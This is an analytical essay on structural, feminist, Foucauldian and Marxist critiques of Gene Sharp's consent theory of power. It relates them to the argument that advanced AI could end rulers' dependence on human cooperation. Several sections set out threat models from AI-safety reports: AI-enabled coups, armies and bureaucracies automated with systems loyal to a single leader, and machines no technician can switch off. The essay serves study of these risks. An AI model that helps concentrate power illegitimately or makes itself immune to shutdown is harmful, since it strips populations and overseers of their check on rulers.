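# Structural and Coercion-Centred Critiques of the Consent Theory of Power, and What They Imply About AI

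## The consent theory of power and the claim that AI ends rulers' need for cooperation

The consent theory of power is the view that a ruler's power comes from other people's obedience and cooperation, and collapses if enough of them withdraw it. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, gave the theory its standard form in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). The social scientist Brian Martin uses the name "consent theory of power" in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), a sympathetic critique. Martin found that activists had taken to the theory much faster than academics had. Nonviolence training often taught a simplified version of it, while scholars had written little about Sharp.

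Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued from a view of power similar to Sharp's. They say that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but that advanced AI could do these people's jobs. If so, the dependence that Sharp attributed to every ruler could end. Sharp's critics doubt that ordinary people had much power to refuse even before AI. Whether their doubts make AI matter less depends on which step of the argument they reject.

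### Sharp's theory, step by step

Sharp (1980) starts from the observation that a ruler has, in his own body and mind, no more power than anyone else, a point he thought too elementary for most people to notice. In *Social Power and Political Freedom*, "ruler" means the chief executive together with ruling groups and all the bodies that command the state. People tend to picture the power of such a group as a granite mountain, which can only change owners (by an election or a coup) or be blown up (by revolution or war). If the power comes from outside the ruler, there is a third option, because the people who supply it can stop doing so.

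Sharp (2013), in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, an abridgement of the 1973 book, lists six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning people's acceptance that the ruler has a right to command
- human resources, meaning how many people obey and help, and how they organise
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of submission or a shared ideology
- material resources, including money, property, transport and communications
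- sanctions, the punishments a ruler can impose

Sharp argues that sanctions also depend on cooperation, even though a ruler with enough police might seem not to need anybody's goodwill. First, people have to carry out the punishment, and the chance of catching a disobedient person depends on how many others are still obeying, so enforcement weakens just when the ruler needs it most. Second, punishment doesn't accomplish what the ruler commanded, since shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch doesn't get the ditch dug. Direct physical force can move people, hold them or take their property, but most of what rulers want requires someone to be willing, for whatever reason, to do it.

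Sharp gives seven reasons why people are willing to obey: habit, fear of sanctions, moral obligation, self-interest, psychological identification with the ruler, indifference, and a lack of confidence in their ability to resist. He thinks most people obey from habit, and that moral obligation and self-interest matter more for a ruler's staff. Because all seven work through the will of the person who obeys, they can weaken, and the six sources of power can weaken with them.

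Finally, Sharp (1990) argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that disobedience thwarts a ruler in proportion to the number of people who disobey, the extent to which institutions refuse along with them, and the degree to which the ruler depends on them. The disobedience has to be collective and outlast the punishments. A ruler can deal with isolated refusers one at a time, so Sharp emphasizes what he calls loci of power, which include churches, unions, villages, professional bodies, and even improvised groups like the workers' councils of the Hungarian uprising of 1956. He concedes that people can control a state least when it has destroyed such bodies and they face it as separate individuals. The theory therefore explains what would bring hated rulers down but does not predict that they will fall.

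The AI argument concerns the third term of that formula, dependence. Sharp held that dependence varies between rulers and between groups, but that every ruler depends on subjects to some degree. The argument is that AI could reduce this dependence to almost zero. Someone could accept Sharp's whole account of how power worked in the past and use it to reach that conclusion.

Sharp uses "consent" and "obedience" more broadly than most readers would expect. Consent includes passive acquiescence and obedience from fear, which he calls "intimidated consent". On his definition, a man who walks to jail under threat has obeyed, unlike one whom the guards drag there. These broad definitions make it easier to maintain that all government rests on consent, but critics dispute whether obedience from fear deserves the name. The AI argument needs only the claim that rulers relied on things that people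 could withhold, whether or not providing them counts as consent.

Sharp also uses "subjects" broadly, to include both the general population and the ruler's paid "helpers" and agents. Martin (2017), in *Gene Sharp, The politics of nonviolent action*, identifies the police and the military as the functionaries whose cooperation counts most, and Sharp thought that an oppressive system disintegrates without its administrators and its agents of repression. From here on, "subjects" means only the population at large, whose labour, taxes and compliance a ruler may need, and "enforcers" means the soldiers, police and officials who carry out orders and punish refusal.

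### The dissolution thesis

The argument about AI has no agreed name. The label "dissolution thesis" is this reference's own, as is the numbering of the steps:

1. Rulers have needed the cooperation of many people.
2. This need has worked as a check on rulers, because the people could refuse.
3. Advanced AI can do the work for which rulers needed those people.
4. So the check goes.

One of its two clearest statements is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group, or a single person, could use AI to seize a state. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this spreads power through society. Advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace all of these people with systems loyal to one leader. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because machines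 would keep the work going, and the leader could later replace even the allies who had helped with the coup. The report states Premise 2 almost word for word when it says that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been "a crucial check on power".

The case for premise 3 is an extrapolation. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matched the human brain in efficiency. For manual work, it cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. An hourly cost does not show that the robot can do the job, and Forethought acknowledges that robots able to match people at every task would require significant further progress. But a plotter does not need to replace everyone, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions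 when the plotters could keep the remaining troops from intervening.

The other statement comes from *Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI developer Anthropic sets out the values it intends its Claude models to have, and which it also uses to train them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that people who tried to seize or entrench power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. They call this need "a natural check", since such actions become difficult or impossible when enough people refuse. They add that advanced AI could remove this check by making those people unnecessary. The passage includes all four steps. Its claim is a little more qualified than the Forethought report's, because it concerns clearly illegitimate uses of power and concludes only that this "could" happen.

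Both statements are about AI more advanced than any that existed when they were written. The Forethought report concerns systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration and other skills useful for taking power, and that can control robots in place of soldiers and labourers. Two of its three routes to a coup also require that governments and armies have already deployed AI widely. Askell and colleagues likewise write of "advanced AI" and of a world it has transformed. AI has improved quickly since April 2025, but deployment is a separate condition, and no state has yet handed its army and civil service over to machines.

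Premise 3 also contains two claims. AI removes the check only if it can do the soldier's work and lacks the soldier's tendency to refuse. On the second claim, Forethought expects pressure to make military and government systems obey the law, but gives three reasons they might end up loyal to a leader anyway. Leaders have an interest in pushing for that loyalty. It is hard to specify what a system should do when the law and an order from the head of state conflict. And in a war or an emergency, people may deploy systems before checking them.

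Askell and colleagues try to restore the possibility of refusal by asking Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. That would keep some check on power, but a less independent one, because whoever trains a model can train it not to refuse. Their document applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, it does not govern the version of Claude deployed to the US military.

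None of this seems to owe much to Sharp directly. Forethought's long list of references includes theorists of civil-military relations and scholars of coups, but not him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same argument briefly, drawing on *The Logic of Political Survival*, a political science book on the coalitions that keep leaders in office. In this argument, a dictator needs supporters who administer the state and prevent uprisings, and who can abandon him if they are dissatisfied. Such a coalition may be quite small. That already changes premise 1, because a ruler who depends on a few thousand well-placed people is in a different position from one who depends on a nation.

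### Dependence on subjects and dependence on enforcers

How well the thesis holds depends on which group AI is supposed to replace. The first group is subjects, from whom a ruler may want labour, taxes and quiet. Labour is the simplest to replace, because a machine can dig Sharp's ditch even if the men refuse. Taxes are nearly as simple if the revenue can come from somewhere else. Forethought compares a state that lives off taxes on AI projects to one that lives off oil, where governments that do not need their citizens' money tend to become less accountable to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, using Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and predicts that governments will respond less to citizens whose support they no longer need. The paper overstates the parallel by saying that most citizens of these countries live in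 abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have used oil money to provide for their citizens, so a ruler who does not need people's taxes may still think it worth paying to keep them quiet.

AI cannot replace compliance, because neither a person nor a machine can keep a curfew on someone else's behalf. If people break the curfew, the ruler can either stop caring or enforce it, and enforcement brings in the second group.

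Enforcers are few compared with subjects, already organised, and often armed, so their refusal can decide a crisis in days. In Sharp's account, a ruler can punish one part of the population only because another part stays loyal and is willing to punish them. If machines did the punishing, a ruler could use force against mass refusal without depending on anyone's loyalty, which is why the automation of armies is central to the Forethought report.

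A ruler can depend on human soldiers without depending on most subjects' work, or the other way round. An oil state today may need little work from most of its subjects but still need human soldiers. In a state with a robot army and a human economy, strikes would still reduce output, but strikers could no longer hope that the troops would refuse to shoot. Showing that AI weakens one kind of dependence therefore does not show that it ends the other.

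### Where the critiques bear on the argument

Critics of the consent theory mostly wrote without AI in mind, and they do not all reject the same thing.

A critic can deny premise 1 and hold that rulers never needed the cooperation of many people, because a small armed group with a secure income was enough. On this view, AI replaces cooperation that did not constrain rulers.

More of the critics deny premise 2. They accept that rulers need people's work and compliance, but doubt that people could withhold them. Martin objects that social structures shape who can refuse and with what consequences. Others point to the need for wages, beliefs that make the existing order seem natural, the difficulty of acting together, or fear. If they are right about some population, there was no working check there for AI to remove, and those people are already in the condition that the AI writers warn of.

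Premise 2 can still be true to a degree, however. Losing a check that works only once in a generation is still a loss. A group's ability to refuse may also restrain a ruler even when nobody uses it. Sharp describes rulers who adjust their policies to keep the goodwill of groups they need, and an observer in such a country would see very little open refusal. So evidence that people seldom refuse does not by itself show that the check was ineffective.

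One could also accept both premises but disagree about whose cooperation rulers need. Perhaps they have always depended on the officer corps, the owners of capital, or a foreign government that funds them, rather than on the crowds who protest. If they depend on the officers, automating the army matters a great deal, and automating offices and factories matters less. Once AI arrives, rulers may also come to depend on the engineers who maintain the systems and the firms that supply the models and chips. In that case step 4 is too strong, because the check on rulers would have passed to a much smaller group instead of disappearing.

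## Brian Martin's objection: social structures decide who can refuse

Brian Martin's 1989 essay makes the broadest case for doubting that people are free to withhold their cooperation. Martin compares Sharp's theory with approaches that start from structures, which are lasting patterns of social relations, such as a labour market or a bureaucracy. These patterns determine what each person can do and with what consequences. Structures consist only of people dealing with one another, but some of these dealings are so regular and entrenched that no participant can change them alone. In Marxist accounts of capitalism, the best-known example, an employer who stops making a profit from his workers will lose to his competitors and go bankrupt, however kind his intentions.

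Martin objected that Sharp's theory is voluntarist, in that it treats obedience as a choice individuals can reverse at will, with little attention to what shapes or blocks that choice. He was not asking whether nonviolent action works. Sharp's seven reasons for obeying, such as habit, fear and lack of self-confidence, mostly describe the mind of the person who obeys. A structural account of a factory worker's obedience would begin with who owns the factory and who else is waiting to take the job.

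### The workers who leave the factory

Martin asks what prevents the employees of a factory from leaving and setting up production on their own somewhere else. Nothing does in principle, but they need premises, and if they move into someone else's building, the police will evict them with little protest from the rest of the community. Meanwhile, their old employer hires replacements without much difficulty. The factory ends up running again, and the system of private property and the labour market are unchanged.

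Sharp could answer that every obstacle the workers face in this example depends on somebody's cooperation. The police could refuse to evict them, and the unemployed could refuse the vacant jobs. He would be right, so the example does not refute his account of where power comes from. But it does show why the others are unlikely to refuse. The workers can decide only for themselves, and each replacement gains a wage by not joining them.

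Even strikes, which withdraw labour only for a limited time and purpose, took many decades to become accepted as legitimate. Squatting and workers' control challenge property directly and are harder still to achieve.

A strike against an oppressive government faces further difficulties. Differences of skill, pay, gender and ethnicity divide the workers. The regime may have tied some of them to itself through favours or corruption, or compromised them by involving them in the repression of a minority. Years of nationalist schooling make it easy to present strikers as tools of a foreign enemy. Many workers also benefit from the system that exploits them, because their wages buy a better life than their parents had. Sharp describes 23 types of strike, but Martin objects that Sharp never examines capitalism as a system of power, and so doesn't explain when workers are able to strike.

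Statistical research gives some support to each side. Butcher and Svensson's *Manufacturing Dissent* (2016), which the War Prevention Initiative has summarised, found that major nonviolent campaigns became more likely as a country's manufacturing grew. The suggested explanation is that manufacturing connects people from different backgrounds, and that organised labour gives them something costly to withhold. This supports Martin's view that the ability to refuse depends on the kind of economy people live in. It also suggests that a structure can make refusal easier, which his factory example leaves out.

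Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) offer some evidence against structural explanations in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings*. They compared several structural models, built on factors such as people's grievances, resources and political opportunities, and used the best predictors to forecast the major nonviolent uprisings of 2011 and 2012. All the models gave mixed results, and Chenoweth and Ulfelder suggest that explanations should put more weight on agency, meaning people's own decisions. However, a failed forecast might also reflect chance or an unmeasured factor. The models also predict when uprisings begin, and people may be able to refuse for years before they try. The result counts against the idea that structure determines everything, which Martin did not believe. He warned against writing about capitalism as if it operated independently of the people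 in it.

### People who are both rulers and subjects

Sharp divides society into those who command the state and everyone else. Martin thinks this division fits a dictatorship reasonably well and most other kinds of power badly. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (2010), an entry for the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, gives the example of a middle-level employee. Such employees can refuse an instruction, and may get a policy or a manager changed. It is much less clear what they would have to refuse to change bureaucracy itself.

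Capitalism raises the same problem. Many families own property and sometimes hire labour, and some very rich people are nominally employees. Sharp does not say whether withdrawing consent from capitalism would mean owning no property, buying nothing from large corporations, or resisting the state that protects property. Martin finds it ironic that a theory best suited to authoritarian regimes has gained its largest following in liberal democracies.

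This objection weakens the dissolution thesis less than it weakens Sharp's theory, because the thesis is mainly about a leader who seizes or entrenches control of a state. Martin thinks the consent picture works best in cases like this, where there is an obvious oppressor. But even a dictator governs through offices, firms and families, and what happens inside them affects how much refusal he is likely to meet.

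Trade unions complicate Sharp's idea of independent bodies, which he called loci of power. They seem to be a perfect example, since workers built them against fierce opposition from employers and governments, but many established unions also control their own members. For instance, they oppose wildcat strikes, which workers start without the union's approval. Unions have also helped to keep women out of certain jobs, sometimes when employers were willing to hire them, though at lower wages. Women's groups, which are also independent bodies, turned to the state for help against these practices and gained some leverage from equal-employment laws.

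So it would be a mistake to measure a population's ability to refuse by counting its unions, churches and associations. But a union that can order its members back to work, as in Martin's example, can usually also call them out on strike together.

Martin's other main case is the Iranian revolution of 1978–79. Iranians overthrew the Shah largely by nonviolent methods, organised through the decentralised networks of the bazaars, and the early months brought some moves towards equality for women. But the revolution quickly turned into a system of centralised repression. Martin attributes this to the bureaucracy and armed forces the Shah left behind, the hierarchy and ideology of Shi'ite Islam, and the international situation. Sharp claimed that changes won by nonviolent action are likely to last because the method itself spreads power. Martin thinks Sharp cannot be more definite than that without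 analysing social structures.

The Iranian case is good evidence of what can follow a successful refusal, but it does not show that structures prevented Iranians from refusing. It may even show the reverse. According to *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), the sociologist Charles Kurzman attributed the uprising to "cognitive liberation", a change in what people believed they could achieve, at a time when objective conditions did not favour success. For the AI argument, the check on rulers worked against the Shah but did not prevent the next government from becoming repressive.

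### Whether women's subordination rests on consent

Patriarchy, the system of beliefs and practices through which men dominate women, is the structure Martin finds hardest to fit into Sharp's scheme. It works through upbringing, the division of labour, discrimination, harassment and violence, and he says it can hardly be "turned off" by simply withdrawing consent. Kate McGuinness goes much further in *A Feminist Critique of Consent* (1993), arguing that power in gender relations does not rest on consent, so withdrawing consent would do little to end that power.

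McGuinness draws part of her case from the political theorist Carole Pateman. Social contract theories, the tradition in which McGuinness places Sharp, explain government as an agreement among free and equal individuals. Pateman argued that these theories assumed an earlier, unspoken contract that put women under men's authority in marriage, and treated this authority as natural. On this view, women never had the standing of individuals who could consent, so they have no consent to withdraw. McGuinness accepts that women can resist, since Sharp himself records many occasions when they did. She thinks their resistance must have some other basis, such as the feminist practice of consciousness-raising.

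She also argues that men can take what they want without women's agreement, adapting Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer's point about rulers who want a territory but not its people. In her version, men appropriate women's time, labour and bodies, and sexual violence restricts what women can do. This is the weakest part of the article. She cites an estimate that 55 to 65 percent of men are violent, which assumes a different attacker for every victim, an assumption she admits is unfounded. The comparison with territory is also strained, because an occupier can hold land while its inhabitants do nothing, but housework and childcare require somebody to do them.

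Her argument about care is stronger, because it shows how a structure can block refusal even where dependence is very great. The sociologist Diane Rothbard Margolis distinguished relations of exchange, in which people trade things they control, from what she called "placing", in which a social position brings duties towards people who have nothing to trade. A worker can threaten an employer by withholding labour, but a mother can't withhold care without harming the child she is trying to protect.

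McGuinness later discussed the article with a group of researchers on nonviolence. When one of them objected that some women do abandon their children, she replied that they do it because they are fed up, not as a strategy of resistance. But she agreed that society would be in deep trouble if people did it collectively. This concedes a good deal to Sharp, because it means that society does depend on women's work and that women lack an acceptable way to use that dependence. She also said she had made sexism look too monolithic and had taken too little account of women's capacity to resist.

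Michael Randle, who has also written on civil resistance, defended Sharp at the same meeting. He thought McGuinness had overstated the importance of consent in Sharp's theory compared with cooperation and compliance. He also recalled Sharp's point that coercion too depends on cooperation, which resisters could try to disrupt. McGuinness answered that the victims of repression would certainly gain if soldiers stopped cooperating, but that the victims could not directly make them stop.

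Martin came to think that the word "consent" was part of the problem, because it can seem to blame women for their own subordination. In his encyclopedia entry, he suggested that "resistance" might have served Sharp better. Changing the word would not affect the AI argument, but McGuinness's exchange with Randle raises a problem for it. The people who suffer most from a ruler may not be the people he depends on. If so, their protection depends on other people's willingness to refuse.

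### Power that shapes the people who obey

The obstacles described so far lie mostly outside the person who might refuse. A more radical version of the charge of voluntarism holds that power also forms that person's wishes and habits. Vinthagen, in *Power as Subordination and Resistance as Disobedience*, develops it from the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. (Stellan Vinthagen is a Swedish scholar of nonviolent movements, and broadly sympathetic to Sharp.)

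For Foucault, power not only forbids things but also shapes how people perceive the world and behave, through techniques of training and accepted ways of speaking, whether or not anybody intends this. Sharp imagines an activist who sees an injustice, decides to resist and acts against power from outside it. Foucault would say that power has already shaped the activist's language, methods and thinking. Vinthagen sums up the difference as one between a struggle for power that takes place between the participants, which is Sharp's view, and one that creates them, which is Foucault's.

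Vinthagen thinks the consent theory survives this seemingly fatal objection. He argues that a routine or a way of speaking has no effect unless people follow it, and that following it is an action, even when people do it unwillingly or without thinking. Power therefore still consists of subordinates' participation, whatever caused it, and weakens when they stop. On this account, Sharp never needed to assume that power leaves people's will untouched. Vinthagen adds that Sharp himself had asked for research into how institutions form people's will, and that Foucault did not believe power determined everything a person does.

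The argument is sound, but it supports less of the theory than it seems to. Vinthagen admits that the claim that citizens hold power in their own hands "may be true and still be impossible in real life". His version supports the first premise of the dissolution thesis, because rulers need people's participation even after shaping their minds, but not the second. If habit and training go deep enough, rulers depend on cooperation that nobody will ever think of withdrawing, which would restrain them very little. How often this happens is an empirical question that Vinthagen's theoretical chapter does not try to settle. Martin raises a related point with the Marxist writer Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, rule that most people accept as natural or desirable because of the institutions and ideas around them.

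Poland's Solidarity movement of the 1980s gives some reason to think that people can reshape a will that power has formed. Balawender (2015), in *Power, Ethics, and the Possibility of Nonviolence*, agrees that Sharp's notion of consent is voluntarist and inadequate. But he argues from the movement's history that participants became capable of collective action by talking to one another and working out shared political views. The strikes grew out of that discussion and then protected the space for more of it. If he is right, people have to build the ability to refuse together, and a government can attack that ability while they are building it, long before any strike.

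Vinthagen makes a further criticism that bears directly on AI. Following Robert Burrowes, another theorist of nonviolence, he says that Sharp overlooks groups that rulers can do without, which are excluded from the system but still subordinate to it. A ruler can also make up for lost support at home with support from abroad. Vinthagen does not think this overturns the theory, but it does mean that resistance has to reach the groups the ruler depends on, which need not be large. In India, the British began to make concessions when about 60,000 people were in prison, a tiny fraction of the population.

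### What Martin grants to Sharp

Martin spends much of his essay defending the theory he criticises, which is unusual for a critique. He concedes that Sharp could fit most of the missing structures into his list of the sources of power: technology under "material resources", people's experience of past struggles under "skills and knowledge", and, with some stretching, bureaucracy and patriarchy under "human resources". But Martin argues that structures would then be only an afterthought, because the theory would still centre on a ruler, his subjects and their consent. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but it does not show that anything in Sharp's theory is false.

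Martin thinks Sharp's theory is far superior to its structural rivals as a guide to action. Activists can understand it quickly and apply it, and they learn from it that even a repressive government is vulnerable. Structural theories give them little direction and can lead to what he calls the familiar "paralysis of analysis".

But a simple theory might lead people into campaigns that social structures will defeat. Martin replies that those who plan nonviolent action often understand local politics very well. They know, for example, which officials are wavering or which union will not strike. A structural analysis would contain the same knowledge, so the most talented and experienced activists may supply what Sharp leaves out. Martin gives no cases to support this, and he accepts that it will not always hold. He therefore suggests adding structures to Sharp's theory, replacing the two camps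 of ruler and subjects with an array of forces that partly support the existing order and partly oppose it.

Martin's later writing keeps this verdict and, if anything, gives more weight to the defence of Sharp. By 2013 he thought that flaws in the consent theory need not harm the rest of Sharp's work, since people can act effectively without a sound theory, just as engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. He still thought the theory fit patriarchy and capitalism poorly. In 2017 he wrote that dividing people into rulers and subjects may be simplistic, but that no other approach has been as useful to activists in practice.

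*Change Agent*, a hostile essay on Sharp's influence in the United States, disputes even the practical value of voluntarism. It traces his influence to the Movement for a New Society, a network founded in 1971 that never had more than about 300 members but trained many activists. According to the essay, the resulting protest culture relies more on public symbolism and media attention than on disrupting production, and is based in nonprofits rather than unions. If so, voluntarism has done practical harm, because activists have neglected the places where refusal would do the most damage to those in power. The essay's argument about cause and effect is weaker. This style of protest did spread as workers lost power, but they may have lost it for other reasons, and Sharp's own list of methods includes many strikes.

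The claim that AI will remove a check on rulers depends on whether people could in fact refuse. The theory's usefulness to activists doesn't show that they could, because a theory can inspire campaigns while exaggerating people's power. Martin's point about local knowledge does apply to the AI argument, because it suggests that structures leave openings that people who know them well can find.

### Technology and the means of refusal

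Martin includes technology among the structures that Sharp neglects. He argues that people's ability to withdraw support depends partly on the infrastructure they rely on. A community that can feed and shelter itself without much outside help can more easily defy an aggressor. Telephones and short-wave radio help people to organise, whereas television carries messages in only one direction.

Martin (1999), in *Social Defence Strategy*, applies this argument to a proposal that a whole population should resist invasions and coups with strikes, boycotts and other noncooperation instead of arms. He holds that a technology is easier to use for some purposes than for others, but doesn't determine how people use it. A brick is best for building walls, but someone can also use it as a doorstop or a weapon. A few large power stations give an occupier something to seize, and the threat to destroy them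 may deter many people from resisting. Local solar and wind power would make that threat much weaker. Martin also discusses the peace researcher Johan Galtung's idea that engineers could design factories so that workers can disable them by removing a crucial part. If the spares were in another country, an occupier could not quickly restart production even by torturing the workers.

No country has ever set up such a system, so the evidence comes from improvised resistance. When Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, people used the radio network to report events, call meetings and advise on tactics. The invaders occupied the stations after a week, and the active phase of the resistance ended. Martin does not claim that all infrastructure matters equally. In *Technology for nonviolent struggle* (2001) he observes that a population's physical survival seldom decides a major struggle.

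Martin's argument extends easily to AI, though he was not writing about it. In his factory example, the employer won because he could find enough other people who had the right skills and were willing to take the jobs. An employer with AI systems able to do the work would not need those people, and the systems could never decide to join the walkout. The eviction also required police officers who were willing to carry it out. In 2001, Martin replied to people who think modern weapons make nonviolent resistance hopeless that "weapons do not operate themselves", but the dissolution thesis predicts that this will stop being true.

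AI would alter social structures, so a structural critic cannot dismiss its effects on the grounds that structures already decide who can refuse. Engineers, doctors or senior officials, whose skills are scarce, could lose much of their power to refuse, whereas workers whom an employer can already replace within a week have little of it to lose. In Vinthagen's terms, more people would join the groups that rulers can do without.

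The link between manufacturing and nonviolent campaigns might also weaken. Butcher and Svensson measure manufacturing by its share of national income, according to the summary of their research. A factory run by machines could contribute as much to national income as one full of workers, but it would not bring workers together or give them labour to withhold.

Vinthagen points out an opposing tendency. He thinks a complex, highly technological society depends more on cooperation in some respects than a simple one does, because a few people at key points can obstruct the whole. AI could continue that tendency, since people have to run the data centres and power supplies it requires. Whether those people could obstruct it would depend partly on how the systems were designed. Galtung wanted factories that the workforce could disable. A ruler who automated his police or his tax office would want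 systems that no employee could switch off, and if he got them, even the technicians who maintained the machines would have little power to refuse.

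## Economic compulsion and the leverage of workers

In Martin's factory example, the workers who walk out lose to the police and replacement workers. Most would probably have gone back anyway once their savings ran out. Marxists think this need for wages is the main thing that keeps people at work under capitalism. This need is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can withdraw their obedience whenever they choose, because a worker may despise both her employer and the government and still have rent to pay.

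Economic compulsion is pressure to obey that comes from needing wages or goods that other people control, without a direct threat of force. But employers also need workers, which gives strikes their leverage. AI could end employers' need for workers while leaving people as dependent on wages as ever.

### How need took over from force

The idea comes from a short passage towards the end of Marx's *Capital Volume One*, where he wrote that "the dull compulsion of economic relations" completes the worker's subjection to the capitalist. Employers still use direct force, but only in exceptional cases. They can usually rely on workers having to work for them, because workers own no land or machinery of their own.

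The rest of the chapter describes how much force it took to reach that point. From the late fifteenth century, English landowners drove peasants off the land faster than the new manufactures could employ them, and Parliament punished those who became vagrants. Under a statute of 1547, a person who refused to work became the slave of whoever had denounced him. Other laws held wages down. Under one Elizabethan statute, an employer who paid more than the legal rate faced ten days in prison, and a worker who accepted it faced twenty-one. Marx thought that by 1813, when Parliament repealed the laws that fixed wages, employers no longer needed them, because workers had no other way to live and had grown up regarding wage labour as natural.

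The same chapter gives some reason to doubt that force had become exceptional. Trade unions were illegal in Britain until 1825. Marx also noted that in 1873 a worker who broke his contract could still face criminal charges, while an employer who broke one faced only a civil suit. It is hard to say how much of a worker's obedience came from needing wages when a court could imprison him for leaving.

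### Mau's third form of power

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau turned Marx's remark into a general theory in a book later published in English as *Mute Compulsion* (2023), and drew on it for an article, *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (2021). Mau objects that most theorists recognise only two forms of power, which they call violence and ideology, or coercion and consent. Violence works through pain and the fear of it, and ideology works through how people understand themselves and the world. Mau argues that these theorists miss a third form, economic power, which works on people's surroundings so that they have to act in a certain way to live.

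Mau illustrates the difference by comparing wage workers with peasants under feudalism. Peasants had land and tools, so a lord who wanted part of their labour had to threaten them. Wage workers have neither, so an employer only has to deny them access to what they need. Nobody threatens the worker with injury, and she does not have to believe anything false. Even if she became convinced that the arrangement was unjust, she would still have to work to get what she needs.

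*An Introduction to Marxism Unlike Any Other*, The Nation's review of Mau's book, compares Mau to Foucault because both look for power where nobody seems to be giving orders. But the kind of power Mau describes, unlike Foucault's, can work without changing what people want.

Sharp could correctly reply that, by his definitions, obeying out of economic need is self-interest, one of his seven reasons for obeying, and therefore consent in his broad sense. But he thought reasons for obeying could weaken when people changed their minds, and this one weakens only when people find another way to make a living.

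The compulsion also has to reach beyond the workplace. An employer could not rely on it if his workers' relatives had farms and could feed them indefinitely. Mau therefore argues that capitalism requires nearly everyone outside the ruling class to lack independent means, including people who never work for wages. Women who did unpaid work at home depended on a husband's wage, and therefore on his employer. During a strike, the people who might support the strikers may thus have nothing to spare.

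Marx and Mau write mainly about obedience to employers. A ruler also benefits from this obedience, because it keeps goods and taxes coming without him having to order anyone to work. Where the state is the main employer, he can also punish disloyalty by dismissing people, which is cheaper than imprisoning them.

Mau claims that economic compulsion operates in every capitalist society, but he does not try to measure how strong it is in a given case. Someone with savings, a union strike fund or unemployment benefit can hold out much longer than someone who lives from one payday to the next. Mau also leaves the relative importance of his three forms of power to historical research. He accepts that economic power needs the state to enforce property rights, as the police do in Martin's factory example.

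### Why exploiters need the people they exploit

Erik Olin Wright, an American sociologist, explained why this dependence also gives workers some power. Wright, in *A Framework of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, defines exploitation by three conditions:

- the exploiters' material welfare depends on the material deprivation of the exploited
- this relation depends on excluding the exploited from certain productive resources, such as land or machinery
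- the exclusion benefits the exploiters because it lets them appropriate the labour of the exploited

When the first two conditions hold without the third, Wright calls the result nonexploitative economic oppression. The oppressors still gain at the other group's expense, but they have no use for its work.

Wright's example is the treatment of indigenous people by European settlers. Settlers in both North America and southern Africa enriched themselves by taking the land. In South Africa they also came to depend on indigenous people as tenant farmers, farm labourers and miners. Wright argues that settlers in North America could respond to resistance with genocide because they did not depend on indigenous people in this way. He quotes the nineteenth-century American saying that "the only good Indian is a dead Indian" and observes that nobody says this about workers.

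The contrast oversimplifies the history. European fur traders relied heavily on Native American hunters. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the army killed most of the Herero people between 1904 and 1908, even though settlers wanted them as labourers. Needing people's work gives a ruler a reason to spare them, but he or his generals may ignore it.

Wright argues that workers have power because they are "conscious agents, not robots", and so always keep some control over how hard they work. Employers have to spend money on supervision and sanctions, and the ability to impose these costs is a form of power. It also gives employers a reason to win workers over, for example by offering promotion within the firm or by supporting ideas that take some account of workers' interests. Oppressors who do not need anyone's labour have much less reason to do this. Wright expects them to aim their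 justifications at their own side, to calm any moral qualms it has.

Wright used robots only as a contrast. But if an employer could replace workers with machines that have no control over their own effort, Wright's third condition would no longer hold. Owners could still exclude the displaced workers from land, machinery and computing power, and benefit from doing so. By his definitions, the workers' situation would have changed from exploitation to nonexploitative oppression, which he regards as more dangerous.

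In *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory*, João Alexandre Peschanski (2012), a sociologist who studied with Wright, argues that Wright is too quick to treat people outside employment as superfluous. He returns to Marx's account of the unemployed as a reserve of labour. They produce nothing for employers, but their presence disciplines the people who do, since employers can quickly replace anyone who demands too much. This is a useful correction for any economy that still employs people. But the role gives the unemployed little protection, because employers benefit from their being available and desperate. If machines did nearly all the work, there would be hardly any employees left to discipline, and the unemployed would lose even this role.

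### Piven's interdependent power

Frances Fox Piven, an American social scientist who studied and took part in poor people's movements, developed a more hopeful account of the same dependence. Piven (2008) begins *Can Power from Below Change the World?* with the puzzle of why people at the bottom sometimes win, as they did in the American mass strikes of the 1930s and the civil rights movement. Sociologists usually explain power by listing resources such as money, prestige, weapons and expertise. People at the top hold most of these, so on this explanation people at the bottom should never win.

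Piven's answer is "interdependent power", which comes from the part people play in other people's lives and work. In *The Power of Disruption* (2015), an interview with Lorraine Minnite, she gives the example of nannies and cleaners in cities like New York and London. If they stop coming to work, the lawyers and managers who employ them may have to stay at home too, which disrupts the firms where those people work. Piven argues that a protest gets its power from people withdrawing their cooperation from a system that relies on it, and that noise and disorder are secondary. Her view is very close to Sharp's, except that she derives the power from the division of labour instead of from consent.

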